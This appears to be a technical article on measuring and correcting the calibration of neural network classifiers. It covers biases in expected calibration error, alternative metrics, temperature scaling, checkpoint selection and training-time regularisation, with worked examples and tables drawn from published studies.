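Between the last two checkpoints, accuracy and the Brier score improve while log loss and expected calibration error get worse, so whether the network overfitted in that time depends on the measure.

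### Low ECE without any learning

ECE is zero at two of these checkpoints, but the first is an untrained network that is right 10% of the time by chance, which matches its 10% confidence. A plot of ECE alone would show calibration that starts out perfect, gets worse and then recovers, without showing that the first network is useless.

Real untrained networks are often worse calibrated than this, because their random weights give the classes unequal logits. For example, ten logits spaced like typical draws from a standard normal distribution give the top class a confidence of about 32%. If accuracy is 10%, the signed gap is +0.22. This agrees with the Gaussian model, in which a classifier with random initial weights starts out overconfident.

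Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, found this overconfidence in untrained fully connected networks. They then trained some of the networks on random noise with random labels, which lowered confidence to about chance level. When these networks later learned from small subsets of CIFAR-10, their confidence stayed close to their accuracy, while networks that skipped the noise phase became overconfident. The work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026, according to KAIST's *AI Learns to Say "I'm Not Sure"*. The experiments used small networks and simple tasks, so they don't show how much the starting weights matter in large models.

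A calibration measure needs to be paired with a measure of how much the model has learned. Accuracy is the simplest choice. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) recommends plotting calibration together with sharpness, which is high when refinement error is low.

### Why ECE tends to come out too high

Chance alone produces some calibration error in any finite test set. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 50 predictions in one bin, all with 60% confidence. On average it gets 30 right, but it could easily get 27 or 34, and ECE counts either result as an error. For n predictions with confidence p, the average size of this chance gap is about

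0.8 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 50 predictions, this is 5.5 percentage points at 60% confidence and 2.5 points at 95%.

The bias changes during training because the scores move. An underfitted model often spreads its predictions over the middle bins, while a model late in training crowds them into the top one. Consider two perfectly calibrated checkpoints, each tested on 400 examples:

| Checkpoint | Confidence scores | Average ECE from chance alone |
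|---|---|---|
| Early | 50 in each of the eight bins from 20% to 100% | 0.048 |
| Late | All 400 at 95% | 0.009 |

Someone comparing these values would conclude that longer training had improved calibration, although neither checkpoint has any calibration error. With 10,000 test examples, the averages fall to about 0.010 and 0.002.

This bias cannot explain why ECE rose late in the CIFAR-10 runs described earlier, because the bias shrinks as predictions crowd into the top bin. It is a bigger problem for claims that short training gives unreliable scores, especially when the test set is small.

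The signed gap doesn't have this upward bias, because chance errors in opposite directions cancel. It still varies from one test set to another, typically by about 2 points for the early checkpoint and 1 point for the late one.

### Errors hidden inside a bin

Wide bins can also make ECE too low. Suppose the top bin covers confidences from 90% to 100% and holds two groups of 200 predictions each. The first group has 91% confidence and is right 94% of the time. The second has 99% confidence and is right 96% of the time. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, although every score in it is off by 3 points. This problem is especially likely with late checkpoints because most of their predictions fall in one bin.

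Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it. After correcting an ImageNet classifier's scores, they measured a calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but concluded from results with more bins that the true error was at least twice as high. However, more bins also increase the upward bias, so a higher measured error doesn't always mean that fewer bins had underestimated it.

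Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured the overall bias by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They fitted curves to the outputs of ten real image classifiers and generated artificial predictions from those curves, so they knew the true calibration error. They used a version of ECE that takes the square root of the average squared gap. With 200 examples and 15 bins, this measure was well above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. The upward bias was generally largest when the true error was smallest.

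In a further simulation, Roelofs and colleagues needed more than 10,000 examples to detect a calibration error of 2% reliably. With fewer than 500 examples, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%.

These results help show which of the earlier differences in ECE are large enough to trust. Khan and Misri tested Laya on 1,065 examples. If a perfectly calibrated model spread that many predictions evenly over ten bins, its ECE would average about 0.03. The increase from 0.067 to 0.206 when Laya trained longer on the same 143 examples is much too large for this bias to explain. The difference between 0.067 and 0.053 in their shortest runs could easily be due to chance.

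### Better estimates of calibration error

One remedy is to choose bin boundaries so that every bin holds the same number of predictions. These bins would separate the two groups in the example above and give an ECE of 0.03. Roelofs and colleagues found that such bins reduced the bias of all three binned estimators they tested on realistic scores, but some bias remains. In the comparison of two perfectly calibrated checkpoints, eight such bins would raise the late checkpoint's average ECE from 0.009 to about 0.025, closer to the early checkpoint's 0.048 but still lower.

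The number of bins also matters. Roelofs and colleagues propose adding equal-sized bins as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. They reason that a model's true accuracy should rise with its confidence, so a drop between bins probably comes from noise.

Another remedy is to subtract the expected contribution of chance. For a bin with n predictions, mean confidence c and accuracy a, the debiased estimate of the squared error is

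(c − a)² − a(1 − a) / (n − 1)

With 50 predictions, 60% confidence and 66% accuracy, the first term is 0.0036 and the second is 0.0046. Subtracting the second from the first gives a slightly negative result, so the 6-point gap is no larger than chance would produce. With 80% accuracy, the result is 0.037, which is clearly positive. The final estimate is the average over all bins, weighted by bin size.

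Meteorologists introduced this correction. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of examples it requires for a given precision grows with the square root of the number of bins, rather than with the number of bins. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the debiased estimate had less bias than their own method for perfectly calibrated models, but more for the realistic, miscalibrated ones.

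A small change in confidence can also change ECE greatly if it moves predictions across a bin edge. Suppose 100 predictions have 79% confidence and 89% accuracy, and another 100 have 81% confidence and 71% accuracy. With a bin edge at 80%, ECE is 0.10. If further training raises the first group's confidence to 81%, all 200 predictions share a bin with 80% accuracy, and ECE drops to 0.01.

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, avoid these jumps by replacing the bins with a moving average:

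1. For each prediction, take the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the confidence.
2. At each point on the confidence scale, average these differences, giving nearby predictions more weight.
3. Average the absolute values over the scale, giving more weight to regions with many predictions.

Smooth ECE sets the width of its moving average automatically, so the user doesn't have to choose it. A wider average gives a lower measured error, and the method uses the width at which the two are equal. Smooth ECE still doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and because it uses absolute values, chance pushes it above zero in a finite sample.

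*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that another measure is also called smooth ECE but uses a fixed width of 0.01. Researchers who report a smooth ECE should therefore say which one they used.

### Log loss and the Brier score

Log loss and the Brier score need no bins. Both combine calibration error with refinement error, but they penalise confident mistakes very differently. For a two-class model, the values for a single prediction are:

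| Prediction | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 90% confidence | 0.105 | 0.02 |
| Right, 99.9% confidence | 0.001 | 0.000002 |
| Wrong, 90% confidence | 2.30 | 1.62 |
| Wrong, 99.9% confidence | 6.91 | 2.00 |

When the confidence of a wrong prediction rises from 90% to 99.9%, its log loss triples but its Brier score increases by less than a quarter. The Brier score cannot exceed 2, while log loss has no upper limit.

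The two measures can therefore disagree about long training. Suppose further training raises confidence from 90% to 99.9% on every prediction without changing any predicted class. Log loss improves only if fewer than 2.2% of predictions are wrong, whereas the Brier score improves if fewer than 5.1% are wrong. For a model with a 4% error rate, log loss gets worse, which suggests overfitting, even though the Brier score improves. The signed gap moves from −0.06 to +0.04, so the model goes from underconfident to overconfident.

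Neither score alone is enough to tell which of the two errors has changed. Berta and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and used temperature scaling to track both parts of the validation log loss during training. The two parts reached their minima at different epochs, and neither was the epoch with the lowest total loss.

### The other classes

The usual ECE measures calibration only for the class the model predicts. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a medical system that reports a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of some other condition. A doctor needs the 10% to be reliable too, even though it isn't the top prediction.

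Class-wise ECE checks each class's probabilities separately and averages the results, so it can reveal errors that cancel out in ordinary ECE. Suppose a model labels 50 photographs "cat" and 50 "dog", all with 80% confidence, and is right on 90% of the "cat" predictions and 70% of the "dog" predictions. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so its ordinary ECE is zero, but its class-wise ECE is 0.10.

With many classes, class-wise ECE tends to be small for a different reason. Most of the probabilities it covers are close to zero, so their errors are small too. In the ten-class example at the start of this section, it is a fifth of the ordinary ECE. A class-wise ECE of 0.02 can therefore mean severe overconfidence, and class-wise values are not comparable with ordinary ones.

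### Which data and which labels

The same model can look calibrated or overconfident depending on the data used to measure its calibration. For example, the small network trained with Muon in *Too Sharp, Too Sure* had a training ECE near zero but was overconfident on test images.

Validation data can also make calibration look better than it is. If a researcher compares 200 checkpoints and picks the one with the lowest validation ECE, that low value is partly luck. A separate test set gives a fairer estimate.

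Label errors can change the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy. *ProSelfLC* (2022) describes image classifiers trained with randomly altered labels. Before the classifiers began to fit the wrong labels, their accuracy was far above their confidence, and the difference was larger with 40% label noise than with 20%. The underconfidence peaked at around 21,000 updates, when this fitting began.

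The likely reason is that 40% noise lowers the average training target for the true class to about 60%, as suggested earlier for Khan and Misri's more recent runs with noisy labels. A model that has learned the real pattern but hasn't memorised individual labels might be right nearly every time when tested against correct labels, with a signed gap of about −0.40. The same model would be right about 60% of the time, and look well calibrated, when tested against labels with the same 40% noise. The underconfidence in this case comes from the training labels and would not by itself show that training was too short.

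### Ranking measures ignore the scale of confidence

Some studies use "calibration" for a different property, which is whether a model gives higher confidence to its better answers. A common measure of this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Another is the prediction-rejection ratio. To calculate it, researchers discard answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, and track the average quality of those that remain. The ratio is

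(area under the model's curve − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order)

A value of 1 means that the model discards its worst answers first, and 0 means that its confidence ranks answers no better than chance.

For example, suppose a model gives four answers with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and only the third is wrong. As answers are discarded, starting with the least confident, the share of right answers among the rest goes from 75% to 67%, 100% and 100%, an average of 85.4%. Random order would average 75% and perfect order 93.8%, so the model achieves 0.56 of the possible gain over random order. AUROC is 0.67, because two of the three right answers have higher confidence than the wrong one.

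Now suppose further training raises the confidences to 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96. The order hasn't changed, so both ranking measures stay the same. But mean confidence has risen from 75% to 97.5% while accuracy is still 75%, so the signed gap has gone from zero to 22.5 percentage points of overconfidence. Growing logits can produce this kind of change, and ranking measures can't detect it.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) defines calibration by the prediction-rejection ratio. The study covers 12 ways of measuring confidence in six language models fine-tuned on translation, question answering and mathematics. The ratio suits tasks such as translation, where quality varies by degree and ECE would need a yes-or-no judgement.

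In runs of ten epochs, the ratio fell by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next, which means that confidence became much worse at sorting good outputs from bad ones. This drop isn't evidence of overconfidence in the sense used for classifiers, because it doesn't show that confidence became too high.

Fine-tuning lowered the ratio in 112 of the 216 combinations of model, task and confidence measure, and raised it in the other 104. This near-even split may be partly an artefact. For the model BART on question answering, the ratio rose by 0.626 when token probability was the confidence measure and fell by 0.638 when it was token entropy. Entropy is high when a model is uncertain, so one would expect opposite results like these if the calculation treated high entropy as high confidence. If it did, some of the apparent improvements are really deteriorations, and vice versa.

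The comparison also mixes the effect of longer training with the effect of first learning the task, since some of the models had not been trained for these tasks beforehand. The ratio fell between the first and last epochs in 110 of the 216 combinations, but only two of these declines were statistically significant.

The study does contain some evidence about the level of confidence. Average token log-probabilities rose with more epochs, often without any improvement in the output. The paper calls an answer "relatively overconfident" if its confidence rises while its quality falls. This definition doesn't compare confidence with accuracy, so an answer whose confidence rises from 20% to 30% could count as relatively overconfident even if half of all answers with 30% confidence are right.

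### A protocol for telling underfitting from overfitting

No single number separates the two, but a small set of measurements usually can:

1. Set aside a test set with reliable labels, and don't use it to choose checkpoints or fit corrections.
2. Train separate runs of several planned lengths, each with its full learning-rate schedule. Keep the data and regularisation the same, and repeat each run with several random seeds.
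3. Report accuracy, mean confidence and the signed gap on both the training and the test data.
4. Draw a reliability diagram with equal-sized bins, and report ECE with the type and number of bins.
5. Estimate how much of the ECE is due to chance. To do this, mark each prediction as right with a probability equal to its confidence, calculate ECE from these artificial results, and repeat many times.
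6. Report log loss on the test data before and after temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on validation data.

The pattern across the runs then suggests a diagnosis:

| Pattern | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Accuracy is near chance and ECE is near zero | The model has learned almost nothing, so its good calibration is of little use |
| Test confidence is below accuracy, and longer runs improve both accuracy and log loss on training and test data | Underfitting, with scores too low |
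| Test confidence is above accuracy, and longer runs improve both accuracy and log loss on training and test data | Underfitting, with scores too high |
| Confidence is below accuracy on both training and test data, and longer runs change little | Strong regularisation, noisy training labels or a model that is too simple |
| Confidence matches accuracy on the training data but is increasingly too high on the test data, and test log loss rises only before temperature scaling | Overfitting of the confidence scores |
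| Test log loss rises even after temperature scaling, while training log loss falls | Overfitting that also makes the model worse at separating the classes |

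## Experiments on when to stop training and how to correct the scores

Long training makes many classifiers overconfident, but fitting a single temperature afterwards can remove most of the resulting calibration error. One view is that long training often does no lasting harm to the scores, so developers should keep training for as long as the corrected scores improve and fix the confidence at the end. The opposing view is that long training erases the difference in scores between clear and doubtful examples, which a temperature cannot restore, so developers should preserve it during training.

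### Choosing a checkpoint by its corrected loss

Ordinary early stopping keeps the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which mixes calibration error with refinement error. Berta and colleagues propose choosing by an estimate of refinement error alone:

1. After every epoch, find the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on the validation set.
2. Record this corrected loss.
3. Keep the checkpoint whose corrected loss is lowest.
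4. Divide that checkpoint's logits by its fitted temperature whenever the model is in use.

The two rules can pick different checkpoints. Suppose a two-class model has the same confidence on every example:

| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Confidence | Log loss | Corrected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Later | 85% | 98% | 0.60 | 0.42 |

Ordinary early stopping keeps the earlier checkpoint. The corrected loss favours the later one, which needs a temperature of about 2.2.

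Fitting a temperature after every epoch is practical because the calculation is simple. If β = 1/T, the loss on one example is log Σₖ exp(βzₖ) − βz_y, and its slope with respect to β is

Σₖ pₖzₖ − z_y

where the pₖ are the corrected probabilities. This slope never falls as β rises, so the average loss has no false minima. Berta and colleagues find the point where the average slope is zero by repeatedly halving an interval, 30 times in all. If the model gets every validation example right, the slope never reaches zero and the best temperature shrinks towards zero. To prevent this, they mix a small share of the uniform distribution into the corrected probabilities.

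The procedure uses the same validation examples to fit the temperature and to measure the corrected loss, so the measured loss could be too low. In tests on tabular data, a version with five-fold cross-validation took more compute and did no better, perhaps because fitting a single number causes little overfitting.

### Tests on images and tabular data

Berta and colleagues trained two image classifiers, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Each run lasted 300 epochs, and they repeated every combination ten times. All the selected checkpoints received a temperature correction, so the differences in test log loss come only from the choice of epoch:

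| Network and data | Chosen by log loss | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by corrected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

Choosing the epoch by corrected loss instead of ordinary loss lowered the test loss by about 3% on CIFAR-100, 2% to 4% on CIFAR-10, and at most 1% on SVHN. The 95% confidence intervals are clearly separate only on CIFAR-100. ECE fell from about 2.0% to 1.6% on CIFAR-100 and was 0.6% or 0.7% under either rule on the other two data sets. A single temperature therefore left little calibration error in any of these networks, and the choice of epoch added a modest gain.

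The tabular tests covered 196 data sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Berta and colleagues trained XGBoost and two neural networks, a simple one and the more advanced RealMLP. They tried 30 random settings for each model and used the validation score to pick both the settings and the epoch. On the 65 data sets with at least 10,000 examples, choosing by corrected loss lowered the test loss in most cases. Choosing by accuracy often gave a poor log loss even after correction.

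On smaller or easier data sets, the results were noisy and no method was clearly better. The advantage became visible at about 10,000 examples, or 1,600 validation examples. Corrected loss also tended to reach its minimum later than ordinary loss, so early stopping on ordinary loss often ended training while the models were still getting better at separating the classes.

### Rankings that reverse after correction

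Much larger reversals appear when researchers combine temperature scaling with averaging. In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) studied cases in which one checkpoint beats another before a correction but loses to it afterwards. Their strongest correction averaged the weights of all of a run's checkpoints up to a chosen epoch, averaged the outputs of eight such runs, and applied temperature scaling.

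They tested it on CIFAR-10, with both the original labels and labels from human annotators, many of which are wrong, and on satellite images with 62 types of land use. The table compares the epoch where a single network's validation loss is lowest to the epoch that is best for the combined model. The last two columns give the combined model's test log loss at those two epochs.

| Data | Best epoch, single network | Best epoch, combined model | Loss at the single network's epoch | Loss at the combined model's epoch |
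|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original labels | 90 | 100 | 0.234 | 0.233 |
| CIFAR-10, 17% wrong labels | 8 | 31 | 0.916 | 0.859 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% wrong labels | 8 | 25 | 1.437 | 1.399 |
| Satellite images | 2 | 50 | 1.494 | 1.305 |

On the satellite images, a single network's test loss rose from 1.58 at epoch 2 to 2.83 at epoch 50, which is severe overfitting by the usual criterion. The combined model was still best at the last epoch.

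When Ranjan and colleagues chose the epoch by error rate instead, the combined model's error on the satellite images fell from 38.0% to 34.9%. This gain must come from the averaging, because temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted classes. They explain the gain by the unstable influence that wrongly labelled examples have on a network. In the CIFAR-10 run with 40% wrong labels, predictions on those examples changed class between epochs about twice as often as predictions on the rest, so averaging can cancel much of their effect.

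In the noisy CIFAR-10 runs, correcting the scores delayed the damage that long training causes by fitting wrong labels, but did not prevent it. The combined models had their lowest validation loss at epochs 25 and 31 of 100.

Ranjan and colleagues saw a similar delay in a language model. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B for six epochs on Guanaco (about 8,900 chat conversations). Between the first and second epochs, the uncorrected model got worse at predicting the next token, while a version with averaged weights and a fitted temperature improved. Choosing the epoch by this corrected version lowered its next-token error from 30.8% to 29.7%. Fine-tuning past the uncorrected model's loss minimum therefore helped, but this gain too must come from the averaging. The experiment did not measure calibration.

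### Tying later training to an early checkpoint

Xie and colleagues take the opposing view, based on training curves in which calibration was best early on. Their method, EUA-Cal, uses an early checkpoint as an "anchor" for the rest of training:

1. Train with log loss up to an early epoch chosen on validation data, and freeze a copy of the model.
2. Record the frozen copy's probabilities for every training example.
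3. For each class, average the copy's internal features over the training examples, giving more weight to those whose true class it found likely. The result is a "prototype" of the class.
4. Turn each example's similarity to the prototypes into a second set of probabilities.
5. Train with log loss plus two penalties, which grow as the model's probabilities move away from the two recorded sets.

The penalties are Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, with strengths α and β. Apart from terms that training cannot change, the whole objective is equivalent to log loss with softened labels. The target for the true class is

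(1 + αp + βq) / (1 + α + β)

where p and q are the probabilities that the frozen predictions and the prototypes give to that class. Suppose both strengths are 0.2, within the recommended range. If p and q are both 98%, the target is 99.4%. If both are 60%, it is 89%. Label smoothing would give the two examples the same target, whereas this method asks for less confidence on the example that the early model found doubtful.

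Xie and colleagues tested whether the anchor has to be early by repeating the training with a late checkpoint in its place. The table shows test ECE for a ResNet-50 on three image data sets, and for Llama3-8B on three sets of science questions:

| Model and data | Ordinary training | Late anchor | Early anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 3.36% | 2.14% | 0.54% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 9.19% | 6.24% | 1.28% |
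| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 5.54% | 3.63% | 1.38% |
| Llama3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 17.24% | 9.71% | 3.60% |
| Llama3-8B, ARC-Easy | 6.54% | 6.64% | 1.67% |
| Llama3-8B, SciQ | 6.42% | 5.11% | 2.19% |

With the early anchor, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of ordinary training. For language models, the anchor was either the model before fine-tuning or a copy saved 5 to 15 steps into fine-tuning. The method also reduced Qwen3-8B-Base's ECE on ARC-Challenge from 8.10% to 2.04%.

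Each penalty usually helped on its own. On CIFAR-10, ECE was 0.75% with only the frozen predictions and 0.83% with only the prototypes. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, the prototypes alone raised ECE from 5.54% to 6.62%.

The early anchor may have worked better than the late one for a simpler reason than lost information. A late checkpoint is very confident about almost every training example, so its targets are close to ordinary labels and do little to limit confidence. A better test would be to soften the late checkpoint's probabilities with a temperature before using them as targets. If the early anchor still worked better, its probabilities would have to contain something that the late ones had lost.

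The main tables also omit the most obvious comparison, an ordinary network with temperature scaling. Berta and colleagues' ResNet-18 had a corrected ECE of 0.7% on CIFAR-10 and 1.6% on CIFAR-100, not far from the 0.54% and 1.28% that Xie and colleagues report for their ResNet-50. The networks and training differ too much to rank the methods, but scaling with a single temperature might achieve most of the same improvement.

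### Better calibrated but harder to correct

A method that lowers confidence during training can make the scores harder to correct later. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, compared ordinary log loss with three forms of regularisation: label smoothing, a penalty on the size of the logits, and focal loss. They trained image classifiers on three data sets and a text classifier on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts. The table shows test ECE before and after temperature scaling, averaged over five runs:

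| Data | Log loss | Label smoothing | Logit penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03% → 0.72% | 1.84% → 1.35% | 1.85% → 1.22% | 1.01% → 0.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43% → 0.95% | 2.72% → 2.54% | 2.93% → 2.71% | 3.00% → 1.39% |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53% → 1.35% | 2.27% → 1.37% | 8.07% → 3.92% | 2.34% → 2.14% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82% → 3.11% | 5.85% → 5.22% | 13.31% → 2.71% | 3.82% → 3.77% |

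Before correction, ordinary training gave the worst calibration on every data set. After correction, it beat the regularised models in 11 of 12 comparisons, though some of the differences were tiny. The exception was the logit penalty on 20 Newsgroups.

The comparison is not entirely fair to regularisation, because Wang and colleagues chose each method's strength based on its ECE before correction. Weaker regularisation might have given better results after temperature scaling.

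They attribute the effect to compressed logits. They measured how hard each training example was to learn by the epoch from which the network always classified it correctly. Under ordinary log loss, the largest logits covered a wide range. Label smoothing and the logit penalty compressed them into a narrow range, with little difference between easy and hard examples.

A made-up two-class example shows why this matters. Half of the test examples are easy and half are hard:

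| Examples | Accuracy | Ordinary network | Ordinary network, temperature 2 | Regularised network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 99.96% | 98% | 86% |
| Hard | 70% | 84.5% | 70% | 82% |

The ordinary network has an ECE of 0.08, and a temperature of 2 corrects it completely. The regularised network has an ECE of zero with ten equal-width bins, because both groups fall into the same bin, where their errors cancel. Each score is still off by 12 points, and no single temperature can bring them to 98% and 70%.

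Wang and colleagues also found that long training with label smoothing harmed calibration in a way that temperature scaling could not fully correct. After each epoch, they chose the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on the test set itself, so a poorly fitted temperature could not explain the result. This lowest possible ECE still rose later in training. The rise began around epoch 10 on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and on the other two data sets it began after the learning rate dropped. Stronger smoothing made the rise larger and earlier.

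In 2024, Deng-Bao Wang and Min-Ling Zhang's *Calibration Bottleneck* applied the idea to a network's internal features and argued that over-compressing them makes the network harder to calibrate. Xie and colleagues tested the paper's method, PLP, as one of their baselines. It lowered ECE on CIFAR-10 from 3.36% to 2.35%, but this was measured without a temperature correction, so it doesn't show whether PLP made the network easier to correct.

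A more recent comparison supports only part of the 2021 finding. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (Horowitz and Gal, 2026) applied temperature scaling to networks trained in eight different ways. After this correction, label smoothing had a higher log loss than ordinary training in all five image settings. Focal loss was better than ordinary training in the four CIFAR settings, by margins that ranged from slight to clear, but worse on Tiny-ImageNet. Label smoothing did beat ordinary training on 20 Newsgroups, so the harm depends on both the method and the data.

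### When new data differ from the validation data

A temperature fitted on validation data can be wrong for data from another source. In the Gaussian model, for example, the right temperature doubles if the classifier's skill halves on new data while the spread of its logits stays the same.

Xie and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues for the claim that corrections fitted after training perform poorly in such cases. In their own test, they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy and measured ECE on three other sets of questions:

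| Test questions | Ordinary fine-tuning | Early anchor |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 18.3% | 9.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 25.4% | 12.5% |

The early anchor reduced ECE by half or more, although accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell by about two percentage points. The remaining ECE is large compared with the same model's 1.7% on new ARC-Easy questions. Anchoring also sets a model's confidence using the original data, so it cannot directly detect a drop in accuracy on other data. The test again did not include a temperature-scaled model, so it is unclear whether one would have done better than the anchored model.

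Ranjan and colleagues' satellite data offer some evidence for long training under a distribution shift. In a second version of the experiment, the validation images differed from the training images, and the test images differed from both. A single network again had its lowest validation loss at epoch 2, while the combined model did best at epoch 50. Training for longer lowered the combined model's test loss from 1.70 to 1.57. But in this setup the temperature could adapt to unfamiliar images before the test, an advantage that a developer with only ordinary validation data would not have.

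### When the validation set is small

Fitting a temperature to one finished model takes little data. Wang and colleagues varied the validation set from 1,000 to 5,000 examples for images and from 200 to 1,000 posts for 20 Newsgroups. Temperature scaling gave ordinary networks a low ECE even with the smaller sets. Histogram binning, which replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin, needed more examples.

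Choosing among hundreds of checkpoints takes more data because they differ only slightly. For a two-class model with 85% accuracy and 85% confidence on every example, the standard error of the average log loss is about 0.05 with 160 validation examples and 0.015 with 1,600. Checkpoints tested on the same examples share some of this noise, but the gains in the image experiments were only between 0 and 0.03. This may be why choosing by corrected loss gave unclear results on small tabular data sets. For small validation sets, Berta and colleagues suggest cross-validation, averaging several models, or a more strongly regularised correction.

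Choosing an early anchor also requires validation data. Xie and colleagues use it to select the anchor's epoch, and ARC-Challenge has only 299 validation questions. A poor choice can hurt accuracy or calibration. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, an anchor from epoch 40 gave lower accuracy than one from epoch 60, while later anchors gave a much higher ECE.

### Errors that one temperature cannot fix

Temperature scaling multiplies every logit by the same factor, so it cannot correct a model that is overconfident about one class and underconfident about another. Matrix scaling can, because it multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds a constant for each class. Berta and colleagues note that the multi-class version of the Gaussian model needs this kind of correction. Matrix scaling has 110 parameters for ten classes and 10,100 for a hundred, so it can easily overfit a small validation set.

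A more flexible correction can perform worse. Isotonic regression can fit any correction that never gives a higher original score a lower corrected score, but it performed considerably worse than temperature scaling on Berta and colleagues' tabular benchmark.

Horowitz and Gal's comparison gives an idea of how much a change in training can add beyond a temperature. Their own method, NeSCal, penalises a network for giving different probabilities to training examples with similar internal features. The table shows how much it lowered test log loss relative to ordinary training, first without temperature scaling and then with both networks corrected:

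| Network and data | Reduction before correction | Reduction after correction |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 10.8% | 8.9% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 11.2% | 0.6% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 11.7% | 5.7% |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 3.9% | 2.2% |

For the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, scaling with a single temperature closed almost the whole gap. In the other four settings, about half or more of the advantage remained. The networks that kept an advantage either separated the classes better or had fewer errors of the kind that a temperature cannot remove. But the differences in ECE between training methods nearly disappeared, with the spread across the four CIFAR settings falling from 2.2–6.3 percentage points to 0.5–1.1.
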